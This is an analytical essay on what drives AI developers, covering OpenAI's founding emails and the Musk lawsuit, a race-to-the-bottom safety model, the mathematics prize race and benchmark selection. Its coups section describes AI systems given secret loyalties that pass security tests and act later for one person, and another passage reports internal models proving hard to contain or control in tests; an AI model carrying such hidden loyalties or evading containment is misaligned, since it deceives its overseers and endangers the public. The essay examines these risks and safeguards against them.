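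Tallarita concludes that someone will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. A single case in which scientists built a nuclear weapon is weak support for that, because it leaves out the cases in which people stopped. For example, Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had made.

The Manhattan Project is a useful test of motive because the scientists' rival dropped out. According to an essay in Scientific American, hundreds of leading scientists had joined to get a bomb before the Nazis did, and the German effort stopped in 1944. Anyone who was there only to beat Germany then had no reason to continue. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left late that year, but almost everyone else stayed. Few could have been sure in 1944 that Germany had no bomb, but they all knew after it surrendered in May 1945. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985),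 Rotblat recalled that colleagues had stayed out of scientific curiosity, to shorten the war with Japan or for the sake of their careers. Fear of a German bomb therefore can't be the whole reason they carried on, though it may explain why they joined.

The comparison does not extend to personal power. Frisch, Peierls and Chadwick worked for governments at war and had no claim on the weapon they made. The founders of an AI company usually own part of it and expect to keep running it. Someone seeking personal power had little to gain by working as a physicist at Los Alamos, but could gain a great deal by leading an AI laboratory.

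### What OpenAI's founders wrote and said

The best evidence about the motives of AI leaders comes from OpenAI's early years, because Musk's lawsuit forced its founders to hand over their private papers. The early emails are full of distrust. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later, he wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI because people should distribute the power of AI widely instead of leaving it to any one company or person.

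But they expected to have a lot of control themselves. In June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk replied, "Agree on all". A committee of five running a charity would have been less of a dictatorship than the one they feared, but it would still have left everyone else without a vote.

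These emails are fairly good evidence that the concern was sincere, since the people who wrote them were not writing for the public and had no AI business to protect. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, made a similar point on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said many of today's AI leaders wrote about the benefits of AI long before they were billionaires running powerful companies. He added that he didn't know their true motives, and that someone might have cynical reasons for wanting to be the person who controlled such a technology.

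The motives of OpenAI's founders became harder to reconcile in 2017, when they decided that a charity couldn't raise enough money and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. On September 13, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He had in mind a board of 12 to 16 people, with 25% of the influence for himself. He wrote that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

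A week later, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but he had also told them he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated being one. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one, and they saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk do the same.

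They were nearly as doubtful about Altman. They didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and they noted that his stated reasons had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. They also criticised themselves for letting a possible financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Their own equity had seemed good enough, so they had not pressed Musk about control. Two colleagues who had negotiated with Altman for weeks couldn't tell what he wanted, so people who read the emails years later should not expect to do much better.

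Musk replied nine minutes later, according to the timestamps. He wrote that he had had enough. They could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Someone who wanted control and had just lost it might react this way, but so might a donor who suspected he was paying for other people's startup, which is the reason Musk gave. His offer to continue as a nonprofit would not have given him the absolute control they feared, which makes it a little less convincing that he simply wanted power.

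OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published before the trial, gives a harsher account. It reports that Musk said he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, that he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI when the founders discussed succession. The remark about his children would be the strongest evidence that Musk wanted power for its own sake, because distrust of Hassabis doesn't explain why he would want them to control AGI. But OpenAI was the defendant, and it paraphrases the remark without quoting any record of it. At the trial, OpenAI argued that Musk had sued because he couldn't have unilateral control, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

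OpenAI also published longer extracts from Brockman's notes, and they change the meaning of his best-known line. Musk's lawyers had presented "then it was a lie" as a near-confession that the founders had misled him. In the full entry, Brockman first writes that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because they might convert it three months later. He seems to have been working out what he could honestly tell Musk, and OpenAI denies that anyone gave Musk a false assurance. But the same entry includes "the true answer is that we want him out", and Brockman expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him.

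Brockman testified that nobody should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI", according to AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI according to Greg Brockman*. He may well have believed this in 2017, but he also wanted to be free of Musk and wondered what would make him a billionaire. All three motives gave him a reason to refuse Musk's terms. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

The trial did not settle any of this. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that after 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had brought his claims too late. The verdict was only advisory, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), but the judge accepted it and threw out the case. Musk said he would appeal. Because the jurors found that the claims were late, they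 never had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust.

### People who would welcome machine successors

Some people in the field don't think it would be a disaster if machines replaced humans. Musk testified that he once raised with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, the prospect of AI killing everyone. Page answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, according to Musk's account as reported in Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026). Musk called the idea insane, and has said that their disagreement helped motivate the creation of OpenAI.

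Musk is not a neutral witness, but he isn't the only source for the story. Readers of Habryka's archive quote a New York Times account of an argument between Musk and Page at a party, which some other guests gathered to hear. In that account, Page described a future in which humans merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed for resources, and the best one won. He called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. This account is milder than Musk's testimony, since a person can hope to merge with machines without being content for them to kill everyone.

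Others have openly defended similar views. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, a leading machine learning researcher, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for such a handover instead of resisting it. They argue that intelligence or experience is what matters, whatever body it occurs in, and that parents don't usually see it as a tragedy when their children outlive and surpass them.

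Critics reply that children don't normally kill their parents, and that nobody has asked the eight billion people whose future is at stake. They also note that machines may have no experiences. If so, a universe full of them might contain nothing of value, however clever they were.

Musk now attracts this criticism. In 2014, he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts a larger one. In October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The philosopher Émile Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace humanity. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it terrifying. Musk didn't write that humans should disappear, and the post could be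 a joke or a remark about the very distant future. But it shows why a founder's fear of a rival's values doesn't reliably predict his own values a decade later.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), present a simple mathematical model of how distrust affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

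A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much worse it considers a rival's safe win than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and the rival has chosen a safety level of 0.9. If our team also chooses 0.9, it wins half the time. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.9 for winning safely plus 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − e) for the rival winning safely, which comes to 0.9 − 0.45e. Now suppose our team could win 70% of the time by cutting its safety to 0.7. Its expected payoff would be 0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − e), or 0.76 − 0.27e.

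| Our team's safety | Chance that we win | Chance of disaster | Payoff if e = 0.5 | Payoff if e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 10% | 0.675 | 0.495 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 24% | 0.625 | 0.517 |

The riskier choice is better for the team once e exceeds about 0.78. The team will then more than double the chance of disaster to keep its rival from winning, even though it considers disaster the worst possible outcome.

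The rival can reason the same way, so the solution has to be a set of safety levels that no team would want to change. Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum, m. If two teams have the same safety level s, and one cuts its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or es, so the gain is des/m. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which is a loss of d/2. The gain equals the loss when s = m/(2e). With n teams, the solution is s = m/(ne), or full safety if that number is above 1.

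Teams therefore choose less safety when there is more enmity or there are more competitors. If m is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams will choose full safety, while five teams will each choose a safety level of only 0.4. Cowen hopes that five companies will roughly tie, which would make it harder for one person to dominate the others, but in this model a tie also gives each company a stronger reason to neglect safety. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams generally take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

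The model leaves out a lot. It has one race with one winner, while real companies release new AI systems every few months and can lose customers if those systems behave badly. It treats safety only as a delay, although some safety research improves products. It also assumes that everyone values disaster at 0, but someone who would welcome machine successors might not. If that person valued a world of machines without humans at 0.5, the riskier choice in the example would become the better one once e passed about 0.39, half the previous threshold.

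The number e also doesn't show why a team wants to beat its rival. A founder who thought a world shaped by the rival would be only a fifth as good would have an enmity of 0.8. So would a founder who cared only about money and expected to earn a fifth as much by coming second, or one who hated the thought of someone else being in charge. All three would cut safety to 0.7, so an outsider couldn't tell them apart by their safety level. But they would respond to different remedies. Proof of the rival's good character would reassure only the founder who feared what the rival would do, and an agreement to share profits would mostly affect the one who wanted money. The founder who wanted to be in charge would probably change course only after losing the chance to be.

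### AI-enabled coups

If leaders' motives are this hard to establish, safeguards have to work even when a leader has the worst motives. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this approach in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They examine how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They worry about the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

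Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways AI could weaken that check.

AI systems openly loyal to a single leader could replace the people whose cooperation that leader would otherwise need. A president might, for example, replace much of the army with autonomous weapons that obey the president personally. The president would then no longer need to persuade human soldiers to fire on a crowd or arrest members of the legislature.

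Another is secret loyalty, where an AI system is built to covertly serve one person or group. The head of an AI company could have a secret loyalty built into a system that the company then sells to the armed forces. The system would pass its security tests and behave normally for years, until the time came to act for the person it secretly served. Researchers have begun to study whether developers could give AI systems secret loyalties and whether auditors could find them.

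The third is exclusive access to AI far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. A few people in a company or government who had this access could use it to gain power gradually until nobody could stop them. They might never need to replace an army or hide anything in the software they sold.

To reduce these dangers, the report recommends that AI companies set and enforce rules against anyone, including their own executives, using their systems to seize power. Companies should also audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced capabilities with several other parties, so that no small group has them alone. The report recommends that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI and supervise the leading projects more closely. Governments should also buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that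 no single company could control all of those systems through a secret loyalty.

Davidson and his co-authors are writing about future systems that are more capable than humans across a wide range of work. Armies and ministries still depend on people, but there is good reason to raise the matter early. Armed forces take years to choose equipment, and a search for a secret loyalty would come too late if the system had already acted on it.

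A more serious objection is that the plot assumes control that developers may not have. If they can't reliably make an AI system do what they want, they can't reliably make it loyal to one person either, and an attempt might end in an accident instead of a dictatorship. That risk is more likely to deter a careful plotter than a reckless one. Better techniques for controlling AI would therefore make a coup easier unless someone also settled whom the AI should obey.

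A hidden loyalty would also be hard to keep secret, because building it in would probably take several engineers, any of whom could expose it. But the more of a company's work AI does, the fewer people would need to know. Competition could also help, because nobody has exclusive access if five companies are roughly level. This is the best argument for the tie that Cowen wants, but a close race also puts pressure on safety.

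The safeguards could also help someone gain power. Closer government supervision restrains a company's founder, but it may give a head of state more influence over the technology. Rules that make an AI system refuse illegal orders restrain the head of state, but they let the company decide what the system will refuse. Whatever the Pentagon's real motives for shutting out Anthropic, a government has reason to worry that a supplier could make its systems refuse to work. Citizens also have reason to worry if their government's AI systems would obey any order. Sharing the strongest systems more widely would reduce both dangers, but it would also give access to more people who want to cause harm.

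## Prestige and professional reward

Few people who work on AI could hope to run a large company, let alone seize a country, but many more could hope to win their colleagues' admiration by being the first to solve a famous problem.

Prestige is standing in the eyes of others, so a triumph that stays secret brings none. Professional reward is what a field offers its members besides a salary, such as publication, promotion, the respect of peers and the pleasure of solving a hard problem. All of these except the pleasure depend on other people knowing about the work.

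A good reputation also attracts customers, so a laboratory at the top of a ranking may enjoy the admiration or may only want the sales. One way to separate these motives is to ask whether the laboratory would still do the work if fewer people knew who had done it. A laboratory that would do the work even if it had to publish anonymously wants the knowledge or the pleasure of finding it. A laboratory that would not work anonymously, but would go ahead if other researchers knew about its role and customers, investors and potential recruits never did, wants prestige. A laboratory that would refuse in both cases is probably using the work as advertising.

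### What states want from national language models

Political scientists have studied prestige between states most closely in the case of nuclear weapons. The usual explanation for why a state builds the bomb is that it faces a threat to its security, often a rival's bomb, that it can't meet in any other way. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), Scott Sagan argued that this explanation leaves too much out, and he added two others.

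One motive is domestic politics. Scientists want laboratories, officers want budgets and politicians want votes, and they may exaggerate a foreign threat to get them. China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, but India did not test one until 1974, when Indira Gandhi's government was in trouble at home, and her popularity rose after the test.

The other is norms, meaning shared beliefs about what a proper state has and does. Leaders may want the bomb for much the same reason they want a national airline or an Olympic team. Sagan's main example is France, where President Charles de Gaulle linked the bomb to the country's standing as a great power. Norms can also favour restraint. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s. Sagan argued that by then, renouncing the bomb had become the respectable thing for a new state to do.

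Prestige belongs mostly under norms, but the two aren't the same. A leader may sincerely believe that a modern country ought to have something and not care whether others admire the country for it. A politician may also want admiration abroad mainly because it wins votes at home.

Many governments now fund their own language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. All three of Sagan's explanations could apply. A foreign supplier might cut off access or impose terms, as the Pentagon feared even an American supplier might. Universities and telephone companies want the grants. And a minister can announce that the country has joined the small group that builds its own AI.

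Switzerland's model, Apertus, is fairly easy to explain without prestige as a motive. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025 after training it on more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which few companies would make the effort to include. They also published how they made it, which helps anyone who wants to inspect it.

The United Arab Emirates' motives are harder to identify. In 2023, a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 40B, a model trained mostly on English text, and publicised its first place on a public ranking of open models. A government worried about losing access to foreign AI would more naturally begin with Arabic, the language of its courts and ministries. It would also gain no military advantage from giving the model away. Prestige better explains the choice of English and the open release, but so does a wish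 to attract engineers and investors. English was also the sensible language for a new team to practise on, because far more text is available in English than in Arabic.

In January 2026, the South Korean government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from its contest to build a national AI model. Naver's entry used a component trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba could not have switched off a component that Naver had already downloaded, so fear of losing supply is a poor explanation for the decision. The government may have feared a hidden flaw or wanted Korean engineers to learn to build every part, but pride in a wholly Korean model would also explain the decision.

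The best evidence that a government wants prestige would be that it chose an impressive model over a useful one. A government that wants security can download a good, openly available foreign model, adapt it and run it on state computers. It will also spend money on spare chips, backups and trained operators, which attract little publicity. A government that wants prestige needs an audience, so it will care about being first and about the size and rank of its model. An outsider could also check a year later whether any ministry uses the model. If none does, security was probably not the main motive, but that doesn't establish prestige, since the government may have funded a well-connected university for domestic political reasons.

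### The contest to solve famous mathematical problems

Companies also compete for prestige in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, such a flow can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit. The company released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

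According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of the model at once and reached the result in 88 hours. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" and said OpenAI would not claim the prize. The prize money was therefore not the motive, and it would not have covered the cost.

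OpenAI said it started on September 1 because its researchers had heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Sam Altman said the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too". Curiosity about what a model can do is a real motive, and it would remain even if results were published anonymously. An obscure problem of similar difficulty would have satisfied that curiosity, but OpenAI chose the remaining Millennium problems and a few others it considered important. The company could fairly say that famous problems make the best test, because we know that many excellent mathematicians have failed to solve them, but those failures are also why solving one brings so much prestige.

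The people behind the rumours were Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent about a year on related problems, using AI from both companies, although neither employer officially backed the project. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and then used the same method to solve the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, replied that "we did not use their prompt or models or proof". Howlett notes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the two methods are similar, however. OpenAI also said it was unlikely, but possible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

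Both sides of that dispute agree that OpenAI started after it heard about other people's success. A company that only wanted the problem solved would have had less reason to hurry once someone else seemed close. It is unclear whose admiration OpenAI wanted. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, summarises Buckmaster's account of the later negotiations. OpenAI's team offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper about their result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. The offer to wait suggests that the team cared what mathematicians thought. Excluding Alpöge looks commercial, since mathematicians don't normally choose co-authors by employer. Buckmaster also alleged that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" The two men's accounts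 of their conversations differ, but if Bubeck said this, he was threatening Buckmaster with the loss of professional rewards.

Three days after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that famous problems used to serve as landmarks because nobody could solve them without new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas until they were fit for a textbook. Companies that rush to announce solutions leave no time to isolate the new methods or cite the people whose work they built on.

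More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week. Tao's signature carries some weight as evidence because he had been optimistic about AI for years. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier. Tao now described companies as racing to build powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

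The companies have a reasonable case for the work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says a major goal is to empower scientists to do research that benefits all of humanity. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but pointed out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as a proof. They already accept some arguments thousands of pages long that no single person can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI's proof may take many people, as interpreting human proofs sometimes has.

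The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that we should aim to enlarge public knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries, and not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He admits fearing for his own job and thinks many of his colleagues confuse that fear with concern for the subject. The medallists do have something to lose, since they won their prestige largely by solving hard problems, but their argument doesn't depend on that, and Nguyen's employer stands to benefit.

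AI companies also have a commercial reason to work on mathematics, apart from prestige. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes a belief in the industry that mechanising proof is key to a more general ability to reason. This would explain why companies train models on mathematics, but not why they hold press briefings about particular theorems.

### Whose name goes on the proof

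Mathematicians give prestige through authorship, so how companies sign their papers is some evidence of what the companies want. In May 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a decades-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with "OpenAI" as the only author. When a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Bubeck objected that the whole company deserved the credit, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that Anthropic lists its model, Claude, as an author.

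Bubeck's reason is fair, because hundreds of people may have helped build the model, but large physics experiments have the same difficulty and their papers sometimes list thousands of names. OpenAI and Anthropic both put a brand where readers expect a person, which gives up a reward their own researchers would value and suits advertising at least as well as prestige.

Many mathematicians want to keep authorship for humans. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, takes this position. Most publishers also refuse to list AI as an author, on the grounds that it can't take responsibility for a paper. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* points out that the Leiden position is a political choice and doesn't follow from an abstract idea of what an author is. Mathematicians are entitled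 to decide what they will honour.

Secrecy is another clue to motive, because scientists usually earn prestige by explaining their methods, while companies often protect their lead by hiding them. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but it took more than a year to publish the methods in a journal. "We retreat behind closed doors because there is now a lot of commercial interest," the mathematician Jim Portegies told Scientific American. Commercial interest seems to have outweighed the prestige of publishing for a while, although writing up and reviewing a paper also takes time.

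Companies' competition to solve famous mathematics problems may soon reveal more about their motives than it does now. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. As AI proofs become ordinary, each should bring less admiration. If companies then lose interest in famous problems, they probably wanted the attention. If they keep working on them without press briefings, we should take their claim to be helping science more seriously.

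### Deployers who want to look modern

Organisations that buy AI can want prestige too. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt a practice because it makes them look rational and up to date, and then keep it separate from their real work. A hospital might announce an AI assistant because every hospital it respects has one, while its doctors work as before. Unlike a buyer who wanted better care, one who wanted to look modern would have little reason to measure whether the tool helped.

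Others claim to use AI when they barely do. In 2019, the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European companies described as AI startups and found no evidence that AI mattered to what about 40% of them sold. It also found that AI startups raised more money than other software companies, which gives companies an incentive to accept the label.

In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for false claims about AI. Delphia had told clients for years that it used AI to analyse their data and pick investments, when it had no such ability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

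These firms wanted clients, so the case is more about advertising than prestige. We should expect this from a regulator that protects investors. It has no reason to pursue a hospital with a chatbot nobody uses, so enforcement cases will make exaggeration look more commercial than it is.

Exaggeration can also damage a company's prestige faster than a regulator can act. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. It had found solutions that other people had already published. The mathematician who keeps the database of those problems called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis called it embarrassing. The Leiden Declaration later told policymakers "Don't believe the hype" and warned them about the industry's commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do, The Next Web reported.

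### What researchers say drives them

Employees may have different motives from their employers. *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), by Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen, used survey data on more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates who worked in companies. Those who cared most about intellectual challenge, independence and money produced more innovations, while those who cared most about job security tended to produce fewer. Pleasure in the work and money seem to be compatible motives, and neither alone explains good industrial research.

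Job offers are better evidence of what scientists value than survey answers are. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared offers that the same young biologists had received from different employers. Companies that let their scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries. These biologists gave up pay for professional reward, though some may have expected their publications to raise their pay later. Leading AI researchers have since become so well paid that they may not make the same trade.

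Concern about consequences is much less uniform. *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI* (Brown, Larasati and colleagues, 2024) reviewed interviews and similar studies with people who build AI. Three recent studies from wealthy countries indicated that attention to social impact depended on personal and professional preference. In one study, 70 developers rated social impact as less important than 135 users did. In another, 21 Australian practitioners worried more about complying with the law than about wider ethical questions.

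This doesn't mean they are indifferent. Many of the 42 people in a European study knew about their organisations' ethics policies but felt they lacked the training to handle anything beyond technical problems such as bias. Thirty-three practitioners at three technology companies described pushback and confusion when they tried to check whether systems worked equally well for different groups, and their companies often put customers ahead of the groups most likely to suffer. One team that Brown and colleagues reviewed concluded that people with no existing interest in social impact would need an incentive to think about it. Publishing a paper offered little such incentive at the time. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). Nearly all appealed to performance, 15% connected the work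 to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

### When a score replaces the aim

Researchers usually compare methods using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. A good score helps a researcher publish and a company sell, so both have reasons to raise it by whatever means is easiest. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern warned that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

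This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a laboratory tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Each score includes some luck, so even if all the versions are equally good, the best score will tend to be too high, and more so the more versions there are. If luck follows a bell curve, the best of two scores will on average be 0.56 standard deviations too high, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of 27 about 2.

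Chatbot Arena is a popular ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on it before releasing its Llama 4 models. The versions differed, so some of the advantage of picking the best one was real. Several members of Singh's team worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, and the ranking's operators disputed parts of their analysis. But Meta's prominent early score belonged to a version it had tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower when the site tested it.

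Academic researchers face a milder version of the same temptation. A paper usually has to show that a new method beats an old one, so its authors have more reason to tune the new method carefully. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018), Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned an old design properly, and it beat several newer designs that had supposedly replaced it. The earlier authors may all have been honest, but they had stopped working on the old method once their careers no longer depended on it.

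The medallists' complaint about mathematics has the same structure, except that the problem arises even when nobody is lucky or careless. Solving a problem was a good measure of understanding because humans had to understand a great deal to do it. An AI that solves the problem another way breaks that connection, even if its proof is perfect. This is the strongest part of their case, and Nguyen's reply only partly answers it. People could study the machine's proof and recover the ideas, but somebody has to reward them for doing so, and for now most of the attention goes to whoever announces the solution.

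### Building what one fears

People can pursue AI research for prestige and pleasure without thinking it is safe, and hardly any other field has so many members who think their work might cause human extinction. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad.

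Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

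Axios didn't say how many employees it meant by "many", and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the ones who talked still worked there, which leaves the question of why they stayed.

Some researchers work on AI because they love the problem itself. In 2015, a New Yorker reporter heard someone ask Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, why he continued his research if he expected people to misuse it. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". His remark is unusually good evidence of motive because it doesn't flatter him. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had spoken about the atomic bomb in similar terms.

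Others say that if they didn't do the work, someone else would. Joseph Redmon's case is a rare test of this claim. He created YOLO, a popular system for recognising objects in images, and announced in February 2020 that he had stopped computer vision research because of its military uses and its effects on privacy. Two months later, a different team released the next version of YOLO, so work on the software did continue without him. The argument is less convincing for the few people who know how to train the largest models, because companies would not compete so fiercely to hire them if they were easy to replace.

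Many employees also hope to make the technology safer from inside. This conflicts with the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. An engineer who is easy to replace probably has little influence over what the company builds, and one who has a lot of influence would slow the company down by leaving. A safety researcher can reconcile the two arguments by saying that others would build the model anyway but would neglect the safety work. That is harder for an engineer whose job is to make the model more capable.

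Employees may keep building a model even if they all want to stop. Suppose 1,000 people work on it, one resignation would delay it by a day, and 500 would halt it. Each person weighs a career, colleagues and perhaps a large shareholding against a one-day delay. Most will stay, although all of them might prefer that 500 left together. Professional reward makes this worse, because someone who resigns alone also loses access to the most interesting problems in the field.

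### The dismissals at OpenAI

Raising a concern inside the company can also carry professional risk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

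The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be true. An employee can break a rule about information while trying to make a system safer, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly against people who cause it trouble. To judge OpenAI's motive, we would want to know three things that aren't public: what information the three shared, what the policy allowed, and whether the company had fired others who did the same thing when their reasons were less awkward for it.

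Whatever the company intended, other safety researchers at OpenAI now have a reason to be more careful about what they tell outsiders. If the rules were unclear, some will stay silent about things they were free to discuss. Legal protection for whistleblowers can reduce the risk of speaking out, but it can't make colleagues friendly or promotion likely.

### When careers favour caution

Those who grant prestige can attach conditions to it. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, began to require authors to discuss the possible effects of their work on society, including harmful ones. A short statement is easy to write without much thought, but the requirement gave researchers who wanted to publish there a reason to consider possible harms, which almost none of the papers in Birhane's sample had mentioned.

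Employees have sometimes used their value to a company to refuse work. In 2018, about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees had more influence as a group than any of them had alone, and Google needed them more than it needed one contract. But the Pentagon found other suppliers, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

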